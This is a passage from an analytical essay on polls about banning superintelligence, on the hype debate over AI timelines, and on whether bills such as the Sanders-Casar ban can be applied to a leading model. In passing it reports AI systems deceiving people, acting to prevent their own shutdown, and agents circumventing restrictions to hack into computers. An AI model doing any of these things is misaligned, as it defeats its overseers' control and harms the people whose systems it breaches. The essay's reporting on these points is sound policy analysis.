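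The second and third questions differed in almost nothing but the alternative they offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that people chose the ban mainly because they rejected having no rules. The institute's questions about local data centres support this reading. When the alternative was a data centre without AI-specific rules, 57 per cent favoured a ban, compared with 38 per cent when the alternative came with guardrails.

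The question probably also made the guardrails more attractive by describing them as protections that models would have to include against extreme risks, including "evading human control". A voter who took this at face value had little reason to prefer a ban, since the guardrails would already prevent the outcome the ban was meant to prevent. But many people favour a ban because they think nobody knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence. This is the main technical dispute, and the question assumed that the guardrails would work. Saying that "companies would have to try to prevent" these risks would have been fairer to people who favour a ban.

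*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71 per cent of respondents to the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37 per cent opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. Those figures add up to 108 per cent, so the wording must have shifted some of the answers. The survey also found that 63 per cent would ban artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, but even more would ban AI-enhanced humans (71 per cent) and robot-human hybrids (72 per cent). Some of the support for banning superintelligence may therefore come from a general dislike of strange technology rather than a judgement about a particular danger.

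Poll questions that combine policies are also hard to interpret. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligent programs. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent against. The package was popular, but some of its supporters might have wanted only the pause or only the ban.

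Poll results also depend on who answers. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone can volunteer to join, and weighted the results to match the electorate, but this may not fully correct for differences between volunteers and the public. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative sample with volunteers from Prolific, a recruitment website. The two groups were similar in age and sex but differed substantially in their attitudes to AI. This kind of error could affect every figure in the table above, but it probably does not explain the fall from 63 to 21 per cent, because the same people answered both questions.

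### Does the label matter?

To find out how much the word "superintelligence" matters, a pollster would have to ask randomly chosen groups the same question with different labels. No such experiment with "AGI" or "superintelligence" seems to exist. GovAI's *Appendix C* describes the closest one, from a 2019 survey. Researchers randomly gave respondents one of four terms, "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and asked which of ten applications used it. This tested what people thought the words covered, but not whether the words changed the policies people wanted.

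Polls suggest that the label used for advanced AI could greatly affect how soon people expect it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 49 per cent expected "expert-level AI" within two years. Public First (2025) found that just over 21 per cent expected "AGI" before the end of the decade, a longer period. The institute's description of expert-level AI is at least as demanding as many definitions of AGI. The samples and answer options also differed, so the label cannot explain the whole gap, but a description with familiar examples, such as diagnosing patients and drafting contracts, may have made the technology seem closer.

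The examples in a survey question can influence the answers. When the 2019 researchers asked whether people supported developing AI, they dealt with this by showing each respondent five applications drawn at random from a list of 14, as GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* explains. No single example could then determine the overall result. In the 2025 poll, everyone read that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations. Some of the 64 per cent may have been reacting to that example, and a random selection of examples would have shown how many.

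There is equally little evidence on how the risk described in a question affects people's answers. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for preferring guardrails to no regulation. But the proposals differed along with the risks, so nobody can tell which caused the variation in support.

There also appears to be no published poll on whether the federal order to call all AI "Super Intelligence" has changed what people take the word to mean. The February 2026 question could serve as a baseline, because it used the word without defining it, seven months before the order. If support for a prohibition fell sharply in a repeat of that poll, one explanation would be that some people now thought the question covered ordinary AI, such as tax software. Polls that define the word would be less likely to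 detect the change.

### Which systems would people ban?

A legislature that wanted to carry out the public's wishes would have to choose among several groups of systems, because the polls described different ones.

| What the question described | Would it cover a model slightly better than today's? | Would it cover a superhuman medical researcher with no other skills? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superhuman AI", far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks (Bryson Gillette) | no | no |
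| "superintelligence", with no definition (Future of Life Institute) | depends on what the respondent pictured | depends on what the respondent pictured |
| AI "smarter than humans" (AI Policy Institute) | yes, for anyone who thinks AI is already smarter | unclear |
| AI more powerful than any that exists (AI Policy Institute) | yes | unclear, since "powerful" has no stated measure |

The third row is a practical problem because many people think AI is already better than humans at some kinds of thinking. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), a July survey of 1,110 adult citizens, found that 33 per cent thought AI was better than humans at complex reasoning questions, while 28 per cent thought it was worse. For creativity, 25 per cent thought AI was better and 37 per cent thought humans were. Someone who judges intelligence by reasoning might therefore think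 a ban on "smarter-than-human AI" covers a product already on sale, while someone who judges it by creativity might think the ban concerns a distant prospect. Both could tell a pollster that they support it.

The medical researcher is a harder case because people want what it would produce. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 67 per cent thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Since 64 per cent also wanted to prevent or delay it, at least 31 per cent must have held both views. These views are compatible, because someone can see a good reason to develop superhuman AI and still find the reasons against it stronger. But a system that cured diseases without wider abilities might provide the benefit without most of the danger. Nobody asked respondents whether they would exempt such a system. Pollsters could find out by describing four or five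 specific systems and asking which of them a ban should cover.

### Preferences without definitions

People can still have reasonable opinions about things they cannot explain. Most voters could not explain how statisticians calculate inflation, but they can reasonably want less of it, and a person who cannot describe nuclear fission can have a sensible view on living next to a reactor. The journalist Taylor Lorenz made a similar point about YouGov's "LLM" question, saying that people can use such a model and understand its purpose without knowing what the letters stand for.

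Polling on nuclear weapons offers a closer parallel. In July 2026, 72 per cent of 1,559 American adults polled were concerned about Pakistan possessing nuclear weapons, but only 34 per cent identified it as a country that has them (YouGov, 2026). At least 38 per cent were therefore concerned without having identified Pakistan as a nuclear power. Their concern was still reasonable, because they knew enough about nuclear weapons to be uneasy about who might have them.

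Opinions about controlling AI are also fairly consistent. The AI Policy Institute found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and Democrats and Republicans differed by only five points. People may agree too readily with a statement like that, but the Future of Life Institute's February poll also asked respondents to choose between two positions: that AI must stay under human control, or that it should have more independence because strict control slows progress and blocks useful systems. Seventy-seven per cent chose human control and 11 per cent chose independence, a choice that does not require a definition of superintelligence.

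It is less clear whether people would keep their views if they knew more. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what current AI can do, and found that 72 per cent of high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. This difference doesn't necessarily show that understanding makes people more cautious, because the test partly measured whether people had heard alarming news. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, an unusually high 46 per cent supported unrestricted development. They may have known more than the test measured, or been overconfident.

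The comparison with inflation works less well for a specific ban. People see prices rise, so experience corrects their idea of inflation even if they never learn the definition, but nobody has lived with a superintelligence. Voters can also rely on specialists to apply a term. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because other people knew the difference. Similarly, a voter can support safety rules for nuclear reactors and let engineers identify the reactors. Specialists disagree about where superintelligence begins, so a legislature that wanted to do what the public wants would still have to decide which systems to ban.

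## Is the prospect under-appreciated or over-appreciated?

Eric Schmidt thinks AI is "under-hyped". O'Sullivan, in the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, complains that the idea of superintelligence has "colonized our collective imagination". Both could be right, because Schmidt is mostly talking about what the technology will do and when, while O'Sullivan is talking about who benefits when everyone discusses it.

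### Four questions that people run together

People who argue about whether superintelligence is under-appreciated or over-appreciated may be arguing about how likely anyone is to build it, how soon, how large the effects would be, or how much attention it gets compared with what it deserves. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, someone can think superintelligence is nearly certain but a century away, or expect it in 2030 and still think that hospitals, courts and power companies would need decades to make much use of it.

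Attention is the easiest to confuse with the rest, because it seems to follow from them. Suppose two officials agree that there is a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then cause a $20 trillion disaster. Both therefore expect a loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × $20 trillion, or $200 billion. Their government is considering a $2 billion research programme on how to control such systems. One official thinks the programme would prevent one disaster in ten, which makes it worth $20 billion. The other thinks nobody can usefully study a machine that doesn't exist yet, and that the programme would prevent only one disaster in a thousand, which makes it worth $200 million, a tenth of its cost. The first will say the government neglects superintelligence and the second that it wastes money on it, although they have the same forecast.

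Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept identical forecasts but act differently because they weigh security against innovation differently. People also measure attention differently. Sinha describes September 2026 as a month when safety concerns "completely hijacked" the conversation about AI, and estimates that this has happened at least once a year since 2023. A technology can fill the newspapers for a month and attract enormous investment from people who want to build it, while very few officials prepare for it.

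### The case that people expect too little

The San Francisco consensus is Schmidt's name for the forecast that superintelligence will follow soon after AI can do AI research. In a March 2026 interview (The Singju Post, 2026), he gave the example of a technology company with a thousand excellent researchers that switches on AI agents able to do the same work. The agents need no housing or salaries, so the company can run as many as its electricity supply allows, perhaps a million, and progress that was already fast becomes much faster. By his account, people in San Francisco expected this "superintelligence moment" within two to three years.

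The example assumes that AI research resembles programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer, so a system can keep practising without new outside data. It also assumes that only electricity is likely to run short, which Schmidt had more or less said in July 2025, according to The Singju Post (2025). If the company instead ran short of good ideas, or had to wait months for experimental results, most of the million agents would have nothing useful to do.

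One of Schmidt's own stories suggests a different shortage, of goals and tests for whether they have been met. A young programmer at a start-up writes a description of what he wants and a test for whether the result is good. He starts the system at seven in the evening, and it finishes at four in the morning, while he is asleep. Schmidt thinks the same job would once have taken him and ten Google programmers six months. But the programmer had to supply the goal and the test, which are often the hard part outside software.

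Schmidt accepts the consensus only with reservations. In July 2025 he thought it would take one and a half or two times as long as the consensus predicted. He expected "specialized savants" in every field within five years, but left open whether they would ever combine into something superhuman. In March 2026 he said that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet" and that the science for humanlike agents did not exist. Eleven months earlier he had used the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that wrote a modest share of a company's code. Models had become far better programmers in the meantime, so he must have raised his standard for the term.

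His argument is mainly about how soon superintelligence will arrive. He admits he doesn't know how large its effects would be: "we certainly don't know what superintelligence will deliver". To conclude that it is "under-hyped", he also has to assume that planning now would help, and he tries to support that assumption by proposing deterrence by sabotage.

The best written case that the prospect is under-appreciated is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, a listener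 who allowed six to eighteen would have done well. In March 2025, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the industry's hype. He reports that his own figures for the end of 2026 turned out to be too low.

This is good evidence about how soon AI acquires particular abilities. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because forecasters who underestimated progress by 2026 could still overestimate progress by 2032, and it is almost no evidence about the size of the effects. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts illustrate the difference between predicting abilities and predicting effects. In 2021, before ChatGPT, he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Collier (2026) calls it "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among his main opponents,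 agree that he was right about the technology, but they write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded.

### The case that people expect too much

Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument is mainly about the size and speed of the effects. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes between inventing an AI method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products. The pace of each stage is limited in different ways, and society feels the effects only after adoption. A hospital has to buy the product, train its staff, change its procedures and perhaps wait for a new law, and a more capable model shortens few of these steps. Air traffic controllers still rely on technology from the middle of the last century, although the costs of the delay are well known.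 Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformative effects to take decades. They also say that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

They are not sceptics about AI, which Narayanan has compared in scale to the industrial revolution. They call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability. By that measure, many improvements in AI also improve the humans it is supposed to beat, so it would be very hard for a machine to far surpass them. A machine could more easily far surpass Bostrom's ordinary adult, whose tools are those of 2014.

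Narayanan has since narrowed the claim. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, defends the thesis "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would produce a superintelligence, because he thinks the main bottlenecks lie outside the machine. But the San Francisco consensus predicts recursive self-improvement, so much of the dispute now depends on whether it is coming.

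In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its work on AI, and some people took it as a sign of an intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that they were skipping several steps. People can delegate a task to AI and still have to help with it. AI can do every task while people run the process that connects the tasks, and an automated process can produce more research without faster progress. Even faster progress need not lead to further acceleration. He compared this to software engineering, where many people had expected a year earlier that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have reached that point and still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off.

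Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. Much of this could be true without undermining the San Francisco consensus, which holds that AI will discover what its builders don't know. The age of the self-improvement idea is no evidence against it, but Newport is right that it lets people skip the technical details.

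Other critics focus on how talk of superintelligence affects policy. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) urged political leaders to check whether worries about superintelligence were diverting resources from known problems, justifying costly policies or excluding civil rights groups from discussions. He pointed to the voluntary promises that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies. These applied only to models more powerful than any that existed, so they placed few demands on the companies over the products they were already bringing to market.

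That argument is about attention, and it is still sensible. O'Shaughnessy supported it with doubts about how likely and how near superintelligence was, and those doubts have held up less well. He thought developers might run out of good training text or money, and that the credit for scientific discoveries "made by AI" belonged to the scientists who had recast the problems. He also cited self-driving vehicles as a huge investment that had yet to pay off. Fortune reported that by November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

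Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why hype about AGI survives disappointment. In ordinary hype, people are promised something soon and lose interest when it doesn't arrive. In "deep hype", they are promised a transformation of civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can check the promise and investors keep paying. It also helps if the technology has no definite purpose. A company that promises a better insulin is in trouble if the insulin fails, but a company that promises general intelligence can move on to another use. This explanation of why AGI attracts so much money and attention could be correct even if AGI were a year away.

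O'Sullivan argues that debate about whether a future machine might wipe out humanity serves a political purpose, because it stops people talking about the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm already dictates and lets company bosses pose as humanity's reluctant guardians. He assumes, reasonably, that attention is scarce, and also that governments have shifted theirs towards speculative systems. One of his examples is an American executive order whose strictest duties fell on large, mostly future models, but President Trump had revoked it almost eleven months before the essay appeared. Britain's taskforce on extreme AI risks is a better example. O'Sullivan also says that human-level AI has stayed "a couple of decades" away since the mid-twentieth century. That criticism was fair for a long time, but forecasters have recently moved their dates closer.

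### The evidence of 2026

In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer in one year, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. Forecasts from 2026 are further apart than ever. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the latest answers on AGI from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Jason Lee's Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares the panel's answer with that of the investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual *State of AI Report* ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast a more specific milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it roughly as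 the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

| Who made the forecast | When | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in the survey cited by Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| San Francisco consensus, by Schmidt's account | March 2026 | superintelligence | 2028 or 2029 |
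| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, as reported by Lee | April and May 2026 | AGI that beats a top-tenth expert at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | 2050 (median) |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | a superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The November forecast was a sudden revision. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given only even odds of such a system before 2029. The group changed their minds because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate historically, which is a wide range to base a date on. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues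 convert into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Other people revised their views too. Later that month, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

METR's estimate suggests that automation has sped up progress at Anthropic, which weakens Narayanan's warning in September that automation need not have that effect. But a company working twice as fast does not yet amount to an intelligence explosion, which would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner.

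Mathematics has provided the clearest test of the forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One year later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. It was the most famous of many results from a ten-day period listed in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), some of them by a 16-year-old running AI from her laptop. The early proof doesn't strictly refute a 60 per cent forecast, but experts who saw a 40 per cent chance of no such result by 2040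 were expecting slower progress.

Schmidt's prediction was more accurate. In July 2025 he predicted AI-based "world class mathematicians" within a year, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled 16 months later. If a world-class mathematician is someone who can solve problems of that rank, the prediction came true a little late. But it may not have come true yet if the job includes choosing the problem, since people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat.

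The economic figures are much less dramatic. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The clearest gains so far have come from building AI rather than using it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, as would the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks a technology needs roughly a human lifetime to reshape the world's economy. Believers in the San Francisco consensus can accept the same figures, since they expect the largest effects after AI takes over AI research, which hasn't happened. Weak productivity gains in 2026 are evidence only against the view that a brilliant model would transform the economy as soon as it went on sale.

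Sales have grown faster than productivity. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from June 2026, grades the predictions that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. It puts AI revenue well behind his rough projection of about $100 billion a year, with Anthropic on course for roughly $20 billion. That assessment was soon out of date, as Fortune reported in November that, according to a securities filing, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone, an annual rate of $68 billion. The scorecard also bears on the theory of deep hype. People can and often do check revenue forecasts, but the scorecard still lists Aschenbrenner's predictions of an intelligence explosion in 2027 to 2029 and superintelligence in the 2030s as "pending".

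Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested fairly soon. The forecasting prediction has barely held so far. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that ten professionals led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the lead was 20 points. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. A donation costs the donor money, but few donors would say it was against their interests, so the study doesn't quite test the prediction, though it does make it look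 less likely to hold.

On this evidence, most people have underestimated how quickly AI gains abilities, and nobody has yet shown that those abilities transform an economy quickly. The same people can hold very different views on these two questions. The panel whose median forecast for AGI is 2050 also thinks rapid progress could raise life expectancy by ten years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

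### Who gains from the forecast

Much of the case against superintelligence talk concerns the motives of the people promoting it. AI companies attract investors by promising enormous change, and O'Sullivan thinks the whole subject is "really" about profit. Schmidt has a commercial interest. In the interview where he called electricity the real constraint and estimated that America would be 92 gigawatts short by 2030, he mentioned that he had started a data centre company. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, suspects a few companies of using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. He defends asking about motives as a reference check rather than an ad hominem attack.

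If a chief executive would announce that superintelligence was near whether or not it was, the announcement is not evidence either way. A listener who thought there was a 20 per cent chance beforehand should still think so afterwards. Many people mistakenly lower their estimate to 5 per cent because the executive is obviously selling something, but sellers praise good products as well as bad ones.

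Motives also matter much less when other people can check the evidence. Anyone with a suitable computer can verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whatever Anthropic earns from the publicity. If Todd's scores are right, the company leaders' forecasts were only modestly too fast, while those of superforecasters, who had much less to sell, were too slow. This may be partly because executives see models before the public does and can spend billions on making their own forecasts come true.

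People who play down superintelligence can have motives too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because readers would like it to be true, as the critique's own author would. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* favours "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". That may well be correct, but it also suits a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Some worried people speak against their own interests. In a survey covered by *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which is how many in their field make a living.

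The argument from motive is also too flexible. Critics call it marketing when executives warn of catastrophe, but they would also call it marketing if executives said their products were harmless, and they would probably have better reason to.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Lee asks how Benaich will score "AGI 2027" when the time comes. Benaich does score his own predictions, and counted two of last year's ten as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. But without a definition of "AGI", he can hardly count this one as a miss. The panel's median of 2050 looks 23 years more cautious, but nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from different expectations about the future and how much from different meanings of "AGI".

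In Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the Microsoft economist Glen Weyl says that superintelligence has been here for thousands of years, because he thinks of it as a collective system that regulates itself. Under this unusual definition, the question of whether the prospect is under-appreciated or over-appreciated no longer applies, because superintelligence is not a future possibility.

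The word "normal" causes as much trouble as "superintelligence". The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. Yet *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to leave most of their big decisions to AI. A believer in the San Francisco consensus could predict the same thing and call it a step towards superintelligence.

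Sometimes the two sides can't identify what they disagree about. When Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not far surpass people at forecasting, Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made human brains as good as possible at it. But they had defined human ability to include tools and training, so the limits of the unaided brain did not bear on their prediction. After reading his reply several times, they could not work out where they and Alexander differed. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people may not know whether a company has built AGI, even afterwards, partly because the concept is so imprecise.

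Better definitions would settle some of this disagreement. "Superhuman AI researcher" is a fairly exact term, and by the end of 2027 outsiders may be able to judge whether any company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. If one would, Kokotajlo's group will have been right about the timing. Narayanan could accept that result and still expect hospitals and courts to take decades to change.

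Definitions help least in deciding how much attention superintelligence should get. The officials' disagreement over the $2 billion programme was about whether the research would work, not about what superintelligence meant or when it might come. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, because a government learns little from a 20 per cent chance of some event unless it also knows how far a given policy would change that figure. Few of the forecasts that people quote in arguments about hype are conditional.

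## Can the definitions in laws and bills be applied?

Leaving a word like "AGI" undefined is more serious in a criminal statute than in an investor's prediction, because a dispute over its meaning could send someone to prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some violations of the bill, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, could carry up to 20 years in prison. Anyone enforcing it would have to decide whether a particular system was a superintelligence, using evidence that a court would accept.

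Lawmakers have tried tests that compare a system with human ability, look for a dangerous trait such as skill at hacking, count the arithmetic operations used to train it, or describe harms it might cause. Representative Brad Sherman has written a bill about the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, presents this mainly as a danger that researchers have neglected. Self-awareness is a reasonable subject for research, but a law that made it a crime to build a self-aware machine would be unworkable, because nobody knows how to test for self-awareness.

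Campaigners can be less exact than lawmakers. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many others, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is strict, close to Bostrom's, and would not cover any system on sale today. The signatories did not have to say how anyone would recognise such a system, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

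Sanders's office quoted the statement in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill he introduced in March 2026. That bill would have halted the construction of AI data centres, which an inspector can recognise from outside. His September bill targets superintelligence itself, so it needs to define the term.

### Two American definitions

Two senators had already written one. Hawley and Blumenthal (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, define "artificial superintelligence" as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all of three characteristics:

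- It can "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve itself, and by doing so could "plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The middle item alone is roughly a definition of AGI. The other two narrow it only slightly because they contain so many qualifications. A system meets the last one if it could *potentially* have an ability that could *plausibly* get round human oversight, even if it lacks that ability now but someone could *easily* add it. Claude Fable 5.2 can work alone for long periods and may match a typical skilled adult at most intellectual tasks, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether it is a superintelligence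 under this bill.

Little would depend on who was right, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence and uses the word only in describing the duties of a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would advise Congress on whether AI was approaching superintelligence and what to do if it was, with nationalisation among the options. Hawley and Blumenthal based the bill's penalties on an exact threshold instead of this vague term. A company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a system would have to join the programme and hand over its code, data or model on request, or pay at least $1 million a day.

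The Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493, attaches its penalties to the vague term. It went through at least two versions in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before the bill itself, covers any system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Much of this wording also appears in the second of the three conditions on the Hawley-Blumenthal list, but a system had to meet all three of those, while in the summary this condition is enough alone. The summary also uses "a broad range" instead of "most", which is easier to satisfy because a system could match people at hundreds of varied tasks without matching them at most tasks.

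The summary therefore describes something much closer to AGI than to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which must *greatly* exceed the *best* human minds. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced his plan on the day OpenAI released Astra, which Greg Brockman said might qualify as AGI. Under the summary's definition, Brockman came close to saying that OpenAI had released the kind of system Sanders wants to ban.

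The sponsors tightened the wording before they introduced the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the ban now covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so matching it no longer counts. This change matters less than it appears to, because a system with uneven abilities is usually somewhat better or worse than people at any given task, and rarely exactly equal. The bill also omits the word "greatly" from Bostrom's definition, which is a larger difference.

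Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British politicians are also considering a ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The American bill is also unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti, but it is specific enough to test on a real model.

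### A leading model under the Sanders-Casar bill

Suppose the bill became law tomorrow and an inspector had to decide whether Claude Fable 5.2 was legal.

The inspector would start with the comparison to human performance and need to know which humans the bill refers to. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of the median skilled adult (the "Competent" level on the Levels of AGI grid) or of the best human ("Superhuman"). Fable 5.2 may have reached the Competent level but is well short of Superhuman.

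The inspector would also need a list of domains or tasks to decide what counts as "most" of them. A prosecutor would probably count the thousands of written tasks in office work, which the model does well. A defence lawyer might prefer the ten abilities that Burnell and colleagues use, because nobody can yet properly measure some of them, such as monitoring one's own thinking. The test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues could not show that the model had *exceeded* a well-educated adult, because it gives full marks for equalling one.

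A system is also a superintelligence under the bill if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Fable 5.2 almost certainly can't, since it has trouble with much simpler planning, such as designing an enjoyable literature course. But no laboratory could test this ability directly and safely, so an inspector of a stronger model would have to infer it from lesser abilities. "Disempowerment" is also vague. In the sponsors' summary, it included "undermining the U.S. government", which doesn't require superintelligence, since people have done it through newspapers.

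The bill's temporary pause would be much easier to apply. It covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Any leading model of late 2026 is very likely above the 10²⁵ threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, though it was far short of AGI on the Hendrycks battery.

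The clause that would probably matter most for Fable 5.2 covers any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", rather than superintelligence itself or computing power. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, an American libertarian magazine, explains that the bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. Schlangen names two of the six, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more.

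| Trait that would make a system illegal | What happens when an inspector applies it |
|---|---|
| automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it | AI already speeds up research at leading companies, but "greatly" has no figure attached |
| getting round restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | a model that is good at chemistry offers some help, and so does a chemistry textbook |
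| deceiving humans | most chatbots can do this if a user asks them to bluff |
| modifying its own functions | it is unclear whether an agent does this when it rewrites its own instructions or tools, without changing the underlying model |

In a September press release, which Schlangen quotes, the sponsors said that today's models have the first two traits, since they "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Sherman's office adds that researchers have found models capable of deliberate deception, which is a third trait. If one trait is enough, Fable 5.2 would be illegal whether or not it was a superintelligence.

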